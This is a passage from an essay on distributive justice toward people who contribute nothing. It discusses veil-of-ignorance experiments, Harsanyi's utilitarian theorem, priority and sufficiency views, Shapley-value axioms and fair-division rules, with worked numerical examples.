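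The transcripts suggest that most groups wanted to prevent destitution while still rewarding work. Some students also mentioned crime, or worried that a high floor would protect people who chose not to work. Frohlich and Oppenheimer compare this with the philosopher R. M. Hare's argument that people insure their houses against fire to rule out a calamity, but would not necessarily give up everything else to make their worst outcome as good as possible. By the same reasoning, a person might give something up to get from X to Y but refuse to do so to get to Z.

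### How far the result counts against Rawls

The vote of 63 to 1 exaggerates the disagreement with Rawls, because a floor can be set at almost any level. A very low floor has the same effect as maximising the average, and a very high one has the same effect as the difference principle. One student noted that too high a floor was "kind of like maximizing the floor". In the first practice exercise, a floor of $11,000 would leave only the distributions with lowest incomes of $12,000 and $13,000, so a typical North American group would have come within $1,000 of Rawls's minimum. The students refused to give the minimum absolute priority, but many of them wanted a fairly high one.

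The test of Harsanyi's view has a similar weakness. The experimenters represented his principle as maximising average income, but he argued for maximising average utility. As the calculation for X, Y and Z showed, these can lead to different choices when poor people gain more from each extra unit. The difference matters a great deal for annual incomes in a real society, which is how most groups talked about the payments. It wouldn't matter much if the students were thinking only about their pay, since a dollar is worth about the same to someone who has just earned $1 as to someone who has earned $3.

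Fear of risk doesn't seem to explain the results. The 1987 experiments measured each student's attitude to risk from the prices they would pay or accept for lottery tickets. Only one weak correlation appeared. Students who were more willing to take risks gave slightly more support to Rawls's principle, which is the opposite of what fear of risk would produce.

Later experiments have mostly found little support for that principle as well. Teng, Yang and Wang list studies in which people behind a veil chose individually, by majority vote or unanimously. In two of them, only 13.7 per cent and 9 per cent of participants acted as the difference principle requires. Swope and colleagues found in their experiment that people behind a veil were less averse to risk than Rawls's theory implies.

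A more recent result supports Rawls more. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues reported five studies with about 2,500 participants. In a game about harvesting trees, some players had dense fields and others had sparse ones. Participants decided whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or increase the group's total harvest. Those who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose to help the worst off than those who did. They also tended to explain their choice in terms of fairness. Participants couldn't set a floor, though, so the result doesn't show whether they wanted the highest possible minimum or just a decent one.

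### Living with the rule

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tested whether people would keep supporting a floor once they had to pay for it. Students first agreed on a rule without knowing what work they would do, then spent three short rounds correcting spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Pay rose steeply with output, so a student who found four mistakes earned $1 and one who found ten earned $13. Under a floor, the experimenters taxed everyone above it at the same rate and gave the money to those below. Of the 18 groups, 15 chose a floor, and three of those also limited the gap between incomes.

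Students who had helped choose the rule continued to support it. Those who received transfers became more productive, although they could have relied on the other students' work. In ten other groups, the experimenters imposed a floor of $9,900 without discussion, and the recipients' output fell.

These results bear on Rawls's worry that people with only a guaranteed minimum would withdraw. The recipients seem to have done so only when they had no say in the rule. But members of the groups under an imposed floor had not talked to one another either, so Frohlich and Oppenheimer could not tell whether the vote or the conversation made the difference. The experiment also lasted only a couple of hours, which is hardly enough time for people to become alienated from a society.

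An incident in a pilot experiment is closer to C's case. One student corrected no mistakes in the first round, and a very productive student was subsidising him. At the start of the second round, the productive student put down his pencil and stared at the weaker student. After about a minute, he apparently saw that the weaker student was trying hard but couldn't do the task. He picked up his pencil and worked as fast as he could for the remaining time, even though the weaker student had nothing to offer in return. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people may object less to supporting someone who can't contribute than to supporting someone who won't.

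### What a group's choice can justify

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think that if people consistently chose the same principle under ideally impartial conditions, it would have a strong claim to be just. They acknowledge that their own conditions were far from ideal. Their subjects were university students, who are young and mostly don't expect to be poor, and the stakes were far smaller than a lifetime's income. They would like to see the experiment repeated with welfare recipients, the working poor and successful entrepreneurs.

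The main difficulty, which better samples wouldn't remove, is that an experiment can show what people choose when they don't know their position but can't establish that such choices have any authority over people who do know it. Gauthier would deny that they do. Even someone who accepts the veil could think that a group had reasoned badly, for instance by underestimating how hard it is to live on $10,000 a year. The experiments are more useful for testing factual assumptions in the philosophical arguments, such as that people can agree on a minimum and will stick to it.

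The experiments are also limited as evidence about powerless agents. Every income class belonged to one of the five students, and in most groups each student could block an agreement. A group could therefore guarantee all its members a minimum without deciding whether it owed anything to an outsider who had no vote.

Some of the students did consider such people. When one suggested that a civilised society should be able to carry at least 10 per cent, another replied that 2 per cent was enough. He wanted to include widows, orphans and "the people that physically and mentally can't take care of themselves".

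## Utilitarian weights: why a positive weight can still mean a zero share

A utilitarian has to consider C, even though C has no vote and nothing to offer, because utilitarianism favors the division that produces the most total welfare, and C's welfare is part of that total. Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up welfare this way. His argument gives C a weight, but it doesn't determine how large the weight is or how many units C should receive.

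### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi presented the argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). In its strongest form it has three premises. The first is that what is better or worse for each person follows expected utility theory, on which a gamble is worth the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. The second is that what is better or worse overall follows the same theory. The third is the strong Pareto condition. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

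(A's weight × A's utility) + (B's weight × B's utility) + (C's weight × C's utility).

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses an example to explain why utilitarianism adds utilities. Ann and Bob are to be given fruit, and both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. If an apple is as good for Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, its utility for her is 0.6. Suppose a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob. On the moral scale, the outcome is worth 0 if both get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas. If a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth 0.7, then replacing Ann's banana with an apple makes the outcome worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.3, then replacing Bob's banana with a strawberry makes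 the outcome worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

We can find the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry by comparing two bets on a coin. In the first bet, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chance of getting each fruit in both bets, so by the Pareto condition the bets are equally good. The second bet is worth half of 0.42 plus half of 0.15. The first is worth half the value of the joint outcome, because two coconuts are worth nothing. So the joint outcome is worth 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57.

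This argument works only if Ann and Bob agree that the coin is fair. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem assumes shared probabilities and fails when people's estimates differ.

### How C gets a weight

The 0.7 and 0.3 in the example are Ann's and Bob's weights. The theorem also allows 0.999 and 0.001, but it does not allow a weight of zero. If C's weight were zero, giving C a blanket that made C better off and nobody worse off would leave the sum unchanged, but strong Pareto requires the sum to rise. A negative weight fails for the same reason.

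Harsanyi's original proof used a weaker condition, that two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, this condition allows zero and negative weights, so a ruler who ignored C could satisfy it. Harsanyi suggested the stronger condition, strong Pareto, in a footnote. Even strong Pareto may not be enough for a society that respects unanimity only approximately. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the obvious approximate version of it does not guarantee positive weights.

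Equal weights also require a way to compare A's welfare with C's, because utilities taken from separate rankings have no common unit, like the scales in Nash's solution. If such comparisons are possible, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes that differ only in who has which level of well-being are equally good. The same scale then applies to everybody, and C's welfare counts as much as A's.

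Harsanyi also argued for impartiality with his own version of the veil of ignorance. A rational and sympathetic observer has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, with that person's tastes, and so ranks prospects by the average of what each place is worth. Moral value is again a sum. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his view that this followed "without any additional ethical postulates". But the observer still has to judge how good it is to eat a banana as Ann compared with eating one as Bob, and an equal chance of being either doesn't settle that.

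Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive equal weights without directly comparing people's welfare. They score each person's worst alternative 0 and best alternative 1, then add up the scores. The rule follows from strong Pareto, a requirement that people's names not matter, and limits on which information can affect the result. In an example they take from Pearce, there are five kindergarten children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the first option. But if the scale also includes the possibility of any of the four dying, an extra toy barely changes their scores, and the option with the cure has the higher total.

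This protects the fifth child, but it might not give C any units. If A, B and C can divide 100 units in any way, and utility is linear, each person's score is their units divided by 100. The scores add up to 1 however they divide the units, so giving C nothing is as good as giving each of them a third.

None of these arguments shows that C belongs to the group. The Pareto condition applies to "everyone", and Hume's masters could satisfy it among themselves without counting the weak creatures. Including those creatures requires a separate moral premise. One candidate is the claim in *Moral Status* that nothing justifies denying the moral importance of any being's interests. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, argues that we owe at least some consideration to quintillions of beings, including invertebrates and some artificial intelligences. Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to accept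 or reject that conclusion.

### Is utility the same as welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism. The utilities in his theorem come from rankings of gambles and may not measure how well off people are. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the total is only about 3.2. A utilitarian would call these outcomes equally good, but the sum of utilities is higher for the equal one.

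Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but point out that the theorem still implies that, if the square root is right, it is also worse for someone to play double or quits with their own well-being than to keep what they have. To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi has to assume that such a bet is always exactly as good as keeping what one has. The philosopher John Broome finds this assumption implausible at first sight.

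Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that talk of amounts of well-being may have had no precise meaning before decision theory. She compares it to calling one cubic package twice as big as another, which could refer to side length, face area or volume. If "twice as well off" was similarly vague, Harsanyi could define it using gambles without changing the subject. She grants that his theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

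Greaves may well be right about the word, but C's share depends on how quickly extra resources lose value as a person gets more of them, and she leaves that open in her reply.

### From weights to shares

Suppose A and C have 100 units to divide, and the total doesn't depend on how they divide it. A's weight is 1 and C's is positive but lower. If utility is linear in units, each unit adds 1 to the weighted sum when A gets it and adds C's weight when C gets it. The sum is therefore highest when A gets everything, even if C's weight is 0.99. C gets no units here, but C's weight still counts, because if two options were equally good for A, the one better for C would have the higher sum.

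An impartial observer could accept a similar result. If a unit is worth 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C, giving A all 100 units produces a total value of 300, while dividing them equally produces 200. Someone with an equal chance of being A, B or C would expect 100 from giving A everything and 66.7 from the equal division, and so would choose to give A everything, despite the risk of being C and getting nothing.

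Extra units usually matter less to people who already have a lot. A standard way to represent this is to give a person with x units a utility of

x^(1 − h) / (1 − h), or log x when h = 1.

With this formula, an extra unit is worth 1 / x^h. Doubling someone's resources halves the value of the next unit when h is 1, and cuts it to a quarter when h is 2. The weighted sum reaches its maximum when moving a tiny amount between A and C would make no difference to it:

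A's weight / (A's share)^h = C's weight / (C's share)^h.

Rearranging this gives

C's share / A's share = (C's weight / A's weight)^(1/h).

The results for a weight of one millionth, against 1 for A, vary enormously.

| h | C's share relative to A's | C's units out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | one trillionth | 0.0000000001 |
| 1 | one millionth | 0.0001 |
| 2 | one thousandth | 0.1 |
| 3 | one hundredth | 1 |

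With equal weights, A and C get 50 units each for any positive h. (When h is 1, this is also the division that Nash's product would select if neither party had anything without an agreement.)

Diminishing marginal utility makes a zero share less likely, but doesn't rule it out. C's share is never quite zero in the table because the formula makes the first sliver of resources infinitely valuable. Suppose instead that A and C each already have one unit, so that receiving x more gives them a utility of log(1 + x). If A receives all 100, the next unit would be worth about 1/101 to A, while C's first unit is worth C's weight. A therefore receives everything unless C's weight is above 1/101.

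### Utility monsters

C can effectively have a low weight even if A's and C's welfare count equally. Suppose A gets a million times as much welfare as C from any amount of resources. This multiplies A's utility in the sum by a million, just as a weight would, so the figures in the table still apply.

Robert Nozick described an extreme case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), "utility monsters" that gain enormously more utility from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give up everything for such a monster, because its gains exceed their losses however much it already has. If its gains were enormous but diminishing, it would at some point benefit less from another unit than a starving person would, and total utility would be higher if the starving person got that unit.

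Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that nobody can imagine the monster's life, even dimly, so intuitions about it are unreliable. This is a fair point about a single human-like monster, though some writers think that digital minds could one day have very high welfare. It also doesn't apply to Sen's more ordinary example in *On Economic Inequality* (1973), in which one of two people has a disability and gets half as much utility as the other from any level of income. Maximizing total utility gives the disabled person less income because of the same disability that already made them worse off. They get 33.3 units out of 100 if utility is logarithmic, and nothing if it is linear.

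Efficiency doesn't always have this effect. Suppose A needs less, so that one unit does as much for A as a hundred do for C. When h is 1/2, A still gets 100 times as much as C, and when h is 1, they get equal shares. When h is 2, C gets ten times as much as A, because A is comfortable after a few units and C is not. Whether an efficient person gets more or less depends on whether the advantage lasts as they become better off.

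### Extra weight for the worse off

Diminishing marginal utility is an empirical claim, so a utilitarian can appeal to it on C's behalf only if it is true. Parfit's priority view (*Equality or Priority?*, 1995) doesn't depend on it. On this view, a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, so each equal gain in a person's welfare adds less moral value than the one before.

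How much this helps C depends on how strong the priority is. Suppose that each unit gives A a million times as much welfare as it gives C, and that neither gets less from later units than from earlier ones. Under mild priority, where moral value is the square root of welfare, C gets 0.0001 units out of 100. Under stronger priority, where it is the logarithm, they get 50 each. Under still stronger priority, where it is minus one divided by welfare, C gets 99.9 but still ends up far worse off than A. Parfit's principle doesn't determine which of these curves is correct.

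The priority view also conflicts with Harsanyi's premises unless people should be as cautious about their own welfare as the view is about everyone's. Suppose that everyone can have either 4 units of welfare for certain or an even chance of 10 or 0. If only expected welfare matters, the gamble is better for each person, since it offers 5 on average. But a prioritarian who ranks options by the expected square root of welfare would choose the certain 4, which scores 2, over the gamble, which scores about 1.6. Prioritarians can avoid this conflict by saying that the gamble is too risky to be better for anyone, or by rejecting the Pareto condition for gambles.

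Neither repair guarantees C a particular amount. If enough well-off people each gain a little, their gains can still outweigh C's loss.

### What a floor costs

A floor does guarantee an amount. Suppose again that utility is linear, with a weight of 1 for A and 0.01 for C. Without a floor, A gets 100 units and the weighted sum is 100. With a floor of 10, A gets 90 and C gets 10, which makes the sum 90 + 0.1 = 90.1. The cost is 9.9, and in general it is

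floor × (A's weight − C's weight).

The more efficiently A turns resources into utility, the more total utility the floor loses. If each unit is worth a million to A and 1 to C, the same floor gives C 10 units of utility and lowers total utility by 9,999,990. The loss can never exceed 10 per cent of the total, though, because A keeps 90 per cent of the resources. A utilitarian will care about the absolute loss, but someone who asks whether A still has a reasonable share will probably care more about the percentage.

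The floor reduces the weighted sum of utilities by less when marginal utility diminishes. With logarithmic utility and the same weights of 1 and 0.01, C gets about one unit even without a floor. Raising C's share to 10 lowers the weighted sum as much as destroying 6.9 of the 100 units before dividing the rest, compared with 9.9 units in the linear case. With equal weights, C already gets 50, so the floor has no effect.

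The number of recipients matters more than efficiency. One floor of 10 takes a tenth of the 100 units, but floors for five people like C take half. If all of Sebo's quintillions of beings have a claim to the same minimum, 100 units can't give any of them a noticeable amount. A large group would need either far more resources or a floor that varies by kind of being.

A floor with absolute priority also violates continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose A could have a million units instead of 90, with a tiny chance that C gets 9 units instead of 10. Continuity implies that the risk is worth taking if the chance is small enough, but an absolute floor prohibits it however small the chance is. That seems too strict, since people take small risks with their own livelihoods every day. A defender of floors could say that the minimum restricts how a rule divides resources and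 isn't meant to protect C against every accident.

### Having enough

Some philosophers think what matters is that people have enough. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally whether some had more than others. In one of his examples, ten people each need at least five units of food or medicine to live, and only 40 units exist. An equal division gives them four units each, and they all die. Giving eight people five units each saves eight lives.

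An equal minimum share can therefore be too small to do anyone any good. But Frankfurt's solution leaves two people with nothing, and if those with the most leverage choose them, C will be one of the two. Drawing lots would give everyone a four in five chance of surviving. With equal weights, a lottery scores no better in Harsanyi's sum than choosing the two in advance, because eight people survive either way. Peter Diamond objected to the theorem in 1967, arguing that a fair chance has value of its own, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists his paper among the main contributions to the debate over distributional equity that followed. A lottery also needs someone to enforce it, but it is the most that a rule can offer C when it is impossible to give everyone a useful share.

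Roger Crisp defended a different threshold in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), the level above which an impartial spectator would no longer feel compassion for someone. Below it, benefits matter more the worse off people are, and they take precedence over benefits to anyone above it. Above it, the worse off get no priority. Crisp thought it absurd, for example, to favour the rich over the super-rich when handing out fine wine.

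Paula Casal criticised such views in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007). She accepted that it is important for people to have enough, but rejected the claim that no other distributive principle matters once they do. If 10 units are enough and C has 10 while A has 80, that claim implies that C has no better case than A for receiving another 30. Most people would disagree. Casal also objected to simply maximising the number of people who have enough. That rule would give a single spare unit to someone with 9 rather than to someone with 2, who needs it more but would still be below the threshold.

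Her criticism leaves room for a floor with another principle above it, such as the utilitarian sum in restricted utility or the priority view.

The harder problem for a floor is that it may require huge sacrifices for tiny gains. Suppose that illness keeps C's welfare at 9.9, just below a threshold of 10, and that treatment to raise it to 10 would use 80 of the 100 units. If reaching the threshold has absolute priority, A and B must give up those units as long as they stay above the threshold themselves. A strict rule would require the treatment even if it raised C's welfare only to 9.95. Crisp made an exception for trivial benefits below the threshold, which deals with the second case and probably the first, though someone then has to decide what is trivial. Counting gains below the threshold a hundred times more than gains above it also avoids absurd sacrifices, but C is then no longer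 guaranteed the minimum when providing it would require a large enough sacrifice from A and B.

Defining the floor in units of resources instead of welfare avoids most of the problem. A floor of 10 units can never take more than 10 units from the others for each person it protects, however little good those units do. But 10 units won't be enough for some people, such as Nussbaum's wheelchair user.

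## Shares for those who add nothing: cooperative games and fair division

Measuring a floor in units of resources does not explain why C is entitled to any of them. Cooperative game theory is useful because it derives rules for dividing a joint product from short lists of axioms, and changing a single axiom can change what C gets.

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a number for each group they could form, called the group's worth. A, B and C are players in such a game, where a group's worth is the number of units it can produce. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each player a share equal to their average marginal contribution. If the players join one at a time, a player's marginal contribution is the amount by which their arrival raises the group's worth. The Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order of arrival.

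| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 40 | 0 |

This is the same division as Nash's, because with two producers the Shapley value gives each what they could make alone plus half the gain from working together. If C's help raised the output of all three from 100 to 101, C would get a third of a unit, because C arrives last in a third of the orders.

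### Why C gets nothing

Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the players to share out the whole product. Under symmetry, two players who add the same amount to every group get the same payoff. Linearity means that each player's payoff in the sum of two games is the sum of their payoffs in those games, and that scaling a game scales the payoffs by the same factor. The null player axiom gives nothing to a null player, someone who adds nothing to any group.

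The example can be split into three smaller games to show how the axioms work together. In the first, A produces 40 units whoever else is present. In the second, B produces 20. In the third, A and B produce an extra 40 if both are present. C is a null player in all three and gets nothing. A keeps the 40 from the first game, B keeps the 20 from the second, and by symmetry they share the third equally. A's total is 60 and B's is 40. Without the null player axiom, the other three would also allow an equal split of 33.3 each.

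The axiom rests on the moral idea that only people who contribute to what a group produces have a claim to a share of it. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, point out that this would justify excluding unemployed people from any share of national income. The idea also conflicts with theories on which need, vulnerability or belonging to the group can give someone a claim.

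The axiom has some merit, though. *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (Babaioff and Feige, 2019) describes three students who rent a flat together and split the rent equally. In one version, the first two students both want room 1, which is worth 90 to the first and 80 to the second. Room 2 is worth 10 to the first and 20 to the second. The third student prefers room 3, which is worthless to the others. If the students choose in random order, the third always gets room 3, but half the time the second gets room 1, although the first values it more.

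A common remedy is to assign the rooms efficiently and add payments so that nobody would rather have another student's room and payment. The first student pays 46.7, and the second and third receive 23.3 each. The efficient assignment is worth only 10 more on average than choosing in random order. The third student had no part in that gain but receives more than twice its value, which leaves the first two worse off than under random order. Babaioff and Feige find this troubling, and it seems unfair. The payment would be easier to defend if the third student had no room, but they already have the one they wanted.

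### Mixing contribution with equality

In 1996 the economist Reinoud Joosten proposed a family of compromises called egalitarian Shapley values. If m is the fraction of the product divided equally, each player gets

(1 − m) × their Shapley value + m × an equal share of the product.

With a mix of 10 per cent, A gets 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 33.3 = 57.3 units, B gets 39.3 and C gets 3.3. This works like a flat tax of 10 per cent on earnings, with the revenue divided equally. A pays 6 units and gets 3.3 back, B pays 4 and gets 3.3 back, and C pays nothing and gets 3.3.

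As long as nobody reduces a group's output, the equal part of the mix guarantees everyone the same minimum share. A 30 per cent mix raises that minimum to 10 units and leaves A with 52 and B with 38. This takes 8 units from A and 2 from B, whereas the earlier floor of 10 took 5 from each. The mix's minimum is also a fraction of the total, and that fraction gets smaller as more people share. With a 10 per cent mix, C would get 2.3 units if A and B produced only 70, and if 98 people like C shared 100 units with A and B, each of the 98 would get a tenth of a unit.

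Many people who cannot contribute, including many young children and seriously ill people, are worse off in this theory than a null player. Suppose looking after C takes time in which the others would have made 5 units. C then lowers the output of any group that includes A or B, so C's Shapley value is −3.3, and C owes the others for the care. With a 10 per cent mix, C's equal share just covers the debt and leaves C with 0.2 units.

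### Other axioms for people who add nothing

One can also replace the axiom that null players get nothing, instead of mixing two rules. In *Null or Nullifying Players* (2007), van den Brink applies it instead to nullifying players, whose presence reduces the worth of any group to zero. If the other axioms stay the same, the only possible rule is equal division, which gives A, B and C 33.3 each.

The new axiom matters because linearity applies it to parts of a game, even when the game as a whole has no nullifying player. If it had one, the whole group would produce nothing and there would be nothing to share. Take the part in which A makes 40 units alone and every other group makes nothing. B and C are nullifying here, since either would ruin A's production by joining. Under the Shapley value, each would give A 6.7 units to compensate for the 40 that A gives up by joining them. Under van den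 Brink's axiom they give nothing, so A gets no credit for what A could make alone. The same goes for what every other group smaller than the whole could make, including A and B together. The moral claim is that what people could have had by staying apart entitles them to no more of what they make together, which removes the leverage that shaped every bargain between A and B.

*Null, nullifying, or dummifying players* (2013), by Casajus and Huettner, contains a more moderate version. A dummifying player prevents cooperation, so the members of any group containing one produce only what each could make alone. If the rule gives a dummifying player exactly what they could make alone, the result is equal surplus division, in which everyone keeps what they could make alone and the gain from cooperation is split equally. A gets 53.3, B gets 33.3 and C gets 13.3, the same as when C had an enforceable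 veto over the Nash bargain. Here C needs no veto, because the rule treats the gain as belonging to all the members of the group.

Another rule, the solidarity value, credits each member of a group with the average of what the members add, so productive partners raise the payoff of members who add nothing.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 per cent mix | 57.3 | 39.3 | 3.3 |
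| Equal surplus division | 53.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| Solidarity value | 43.9 | 35.6 | 20.6 |
| Equal division | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Every rule except the first leaves A and B together with less than the 100 units they could share without C, so self-interest wouldn't lead them to accept those rules.

### How large should the mix be?

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues weaken the null player axiom so that a null player's payoff may depend on how much the group produces, but not on who produces it. Together with efficiency, linearity and symmetry, the weaker axiom allows any mix of equal division and the Shapley value, including absurd ones. Giving equal division a weight of minus 10 per cent would make C pay 3.3 units to the others. A weight of 150 per cent would give 20 to A, 30 to B and 50 to C.

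*Null players, solidarity, and the egalitarian Shapley values* (Casajus and Huettner, 2013) excludes these cases with two further conditions. The first protects unproductive people from exploitation by requiring that null players never receive a negative share when the group's total output is zero or more. The second, called desirability, requires that someone who adds at least as much as another player to every group gets at least as much, so productive people don't end up behind those who contribute less. Together with efficiency and linearity, these conditions leave only mixes between 0 and 100 per cent.

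The same range follows from a condition in *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism* (2013), by van den Brink, Funaki and Ju. A player's payoff must not fall if neither the player's contributions nor the group's total output falls. This lets people share in general prosperity while their pay still depends on their work.

The Shapley value satisfies all these conditions, so none of them guarantees C anything. Another axiom could require that null players get something whenever the group produces something, but a mixing weight of one in a billion would satisfy it.

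Van den Brink and colleagues show that choosing the mix amounts to choosing how two people would divide what they produce. Each keeps a fixed fraction of what they could make alone, and they split the rest equally. With a 10 per cent mix and no C, A keeps 36 and B keeps 18, and they split the remaining 46, leaving them with 59 and 41. Choosing that fraction for A and B therefore also determines what C gets. This seems like the wrong way to set C's share, because A and B might reasonably want to keep everything they could make alone and still think that C should have enough to eat.

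Van den Brink and colleagues also model the mix as the result of bargaining, in which a higher risk that negotiations break down leads to a more equal outcome. Another of their results helps explain this by showing that a 10 per cent mix gives the same payoffs as the Shapley value of a game in which every group except the full one loses 10 per cent of its worth. A and B would then make only 90 units without C. C's participation adds the last 10, and C gets a third of that. C's 3.3 units can therefore be either a gift that the rule requires or compensation for C's cooperation. If A and B can really make 100 units without C, the 3.3 units can only be a gift.

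### Goods that nobody made

All these rules divide something that A and B produced. The null player axiom is much harder to defend for goods that nobody produced, because then everyone has contributed nothing.

The usual minimum for dividing such goods is the fair share guarantee, which requires that each of n people get at least 1/n of the total value, by their own valuation. In *On the fair division of a random object*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019) trace it to the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus in 1948. If the goods are divisible, dividing every good equally always meets this standard. When people want different things, they can often all do better than an equal split.

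Suppose A, B and C find a wild orchard and a pond. A wants only the orchard, B wants only the pond, and C likes both equally. Each values the two together at 100, so splitting both equally gives each of them a share worth 33.3. But A has no use for a third of the pond, and B has no use for a third of the orchard.

*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) compares two rules for problems like this. The egalitarian rule aims for an efficient division that gives everyone the same, highest possible fraction of their own total. Here, A gets half the orchard, B gets half the pond and C gets half of each, so everyone receives 50, above the guaranteed 33.3.

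The competitive rule gives everyone the same budget and sets prices at which people want to buy exactly what is available. With a budget of 1 each, the orchard and the pond both cost 1.5. A buys two thirds of the orchard, B buys two thirds of the pond and C buys the remaining third of each. A and B each get 66.7, but C gets only 33.3.

For divisible goods, the competitive rule also maximises the product of everyone's utilities, so it amounts to Nash's solution with a disagreement point of zero. That solution gave C nothing when A and B were dividing their own output. Here it gives C a third because nobody can take any of the goods without C's agreement, and C's equal budget has the same effect in practice as that veto.

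A and B still get all the gains from trade. If everyone started with a third of each good, A and B could swap their unwanted thirds and reach 66.7 each without involving C. C is a null player in that exchange and gets only the guaranteed share. Bogomolnaia and colleagues think this is fairer than the egalitarian division, which gives C half of both goods. They also show that adding goods never makes anyone worse off under the competitive rule, but can under the egalitarian rule. In one of their examples, a person who had all of their favourite good loses 4/59 of it when a new good appears that only the other two want, so someone in that position would have a reason to hide the new good.

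These are good reasons to prefer the competitive rule in general, but they matter less if C is poor. Both rules compare each person's share with that person's own valuation of everything. Neither accounts for whether 33.3 is enough for C to live on, or whether A and B already have plenty of food at home.

Guaranteeing a fair share can also reduce total welfare. The 2019 paper describes two repairmen who divide incoming jobs. If each job goes to whoever minds it less, their total expected burden is 3, but one of them bears 2.75 of it. If they tossed a coin for every job, his burden would be only 2. Capping his burden at 2 raises the total to about 3.19, a modest increase. The loss can be much larger in large groups. In the worst case with 10,000 people sharing a good, the highest possible total welfare is about 50 times what the paper's best rules achieve.

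### When some people are entitled to more

The guarantee of 1/n depends on everyone having an equal claim, but partners who invested different amounts in a business have unequal claims, as do delegates who represent populations of different sizes. In *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements*, Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021) describe an extension for divisible goods in which someone entitled to a tenth of the goods must get at least a tenth of their total value. If A and B were each entitled to 45 per cent of the orchard and pond and C to 10 per cent, C's guarantee would fall from 33.3 to 10. The competitive rule with budgets in the same proportions would give A and B 90 each and C exactly 10. An entitlement of zero guarantees nothing, so the fair share guarantee protects C only after someone has decided that C has a claim.

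A small claim may be worth nothing if the goods are indivisible. Suppose there are five equally good houses and C is entitled to a tenth of them, or half a house. Babaioff and colleagues define a person's "AnyPrice share" as the value they could be sure of buying with a budget equal to their entitlement if an adversary set prices that add up to 1. If each house is priced at a fifth, C can't buy one with a budget of a tenth, so C's AnyPrice share is zero. They prove that it is always possible to give everyone at least three fifths of their AnyPrice share, but this guarantees C nothing.

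Cash can solve this problem, since the people who get the houses can pay C. In *Fair Division with money and prices*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2022) think that equal rights to a set of goods should always be worth something. They imagine two people who share several identical goods. Frugal needs only one of them, while Greedy gets no benefit without all of them. An auction of the whole set could guarantee each person half of its value, but Bogomolnaia and Moulin think Frugal deserves more because she is easier to share with. Under the rule they favour, one person sets prices and the other chooses what to buy. With nine goods, this guarantees Frugal nine tenths of the value and Greedy one tenth. That makes sense if Greedy is a collector who wants a complete set, but it penalises him for being ill if he is a patient who needs all nine doses of a medicine.

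### Who had a claim to the land?

In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner argued that natural resources should be divided equally. Everything people make, he reasoned, ultimately comes from materials that nobody made. If the first to arrive could take everything, those who came later would not be free to do anything without permission. He concluded that anyone who takes more than an equal share owes the value of the excess to a global fund that pays everyone equally.

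In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick had treated natural resources as unowned rather than jointly owned, so people may take them without paying rent. Like Gauthier after him, he added only a Lockean condition, that others be no worse off than if the resources had remained open to all. In the earlier example of the beach that A fences off, suppose B would have paid 18 units to use the bare land. On Steiner's view, the beach itself is worth 18 units and C is owed 6. On Nozick's, C is owed at most what C used to collect there, and nothing if C was too weak to collect anything. Nozick's condition therefore leaves out many of those with the least power, because it protects only people who could have used the beach.

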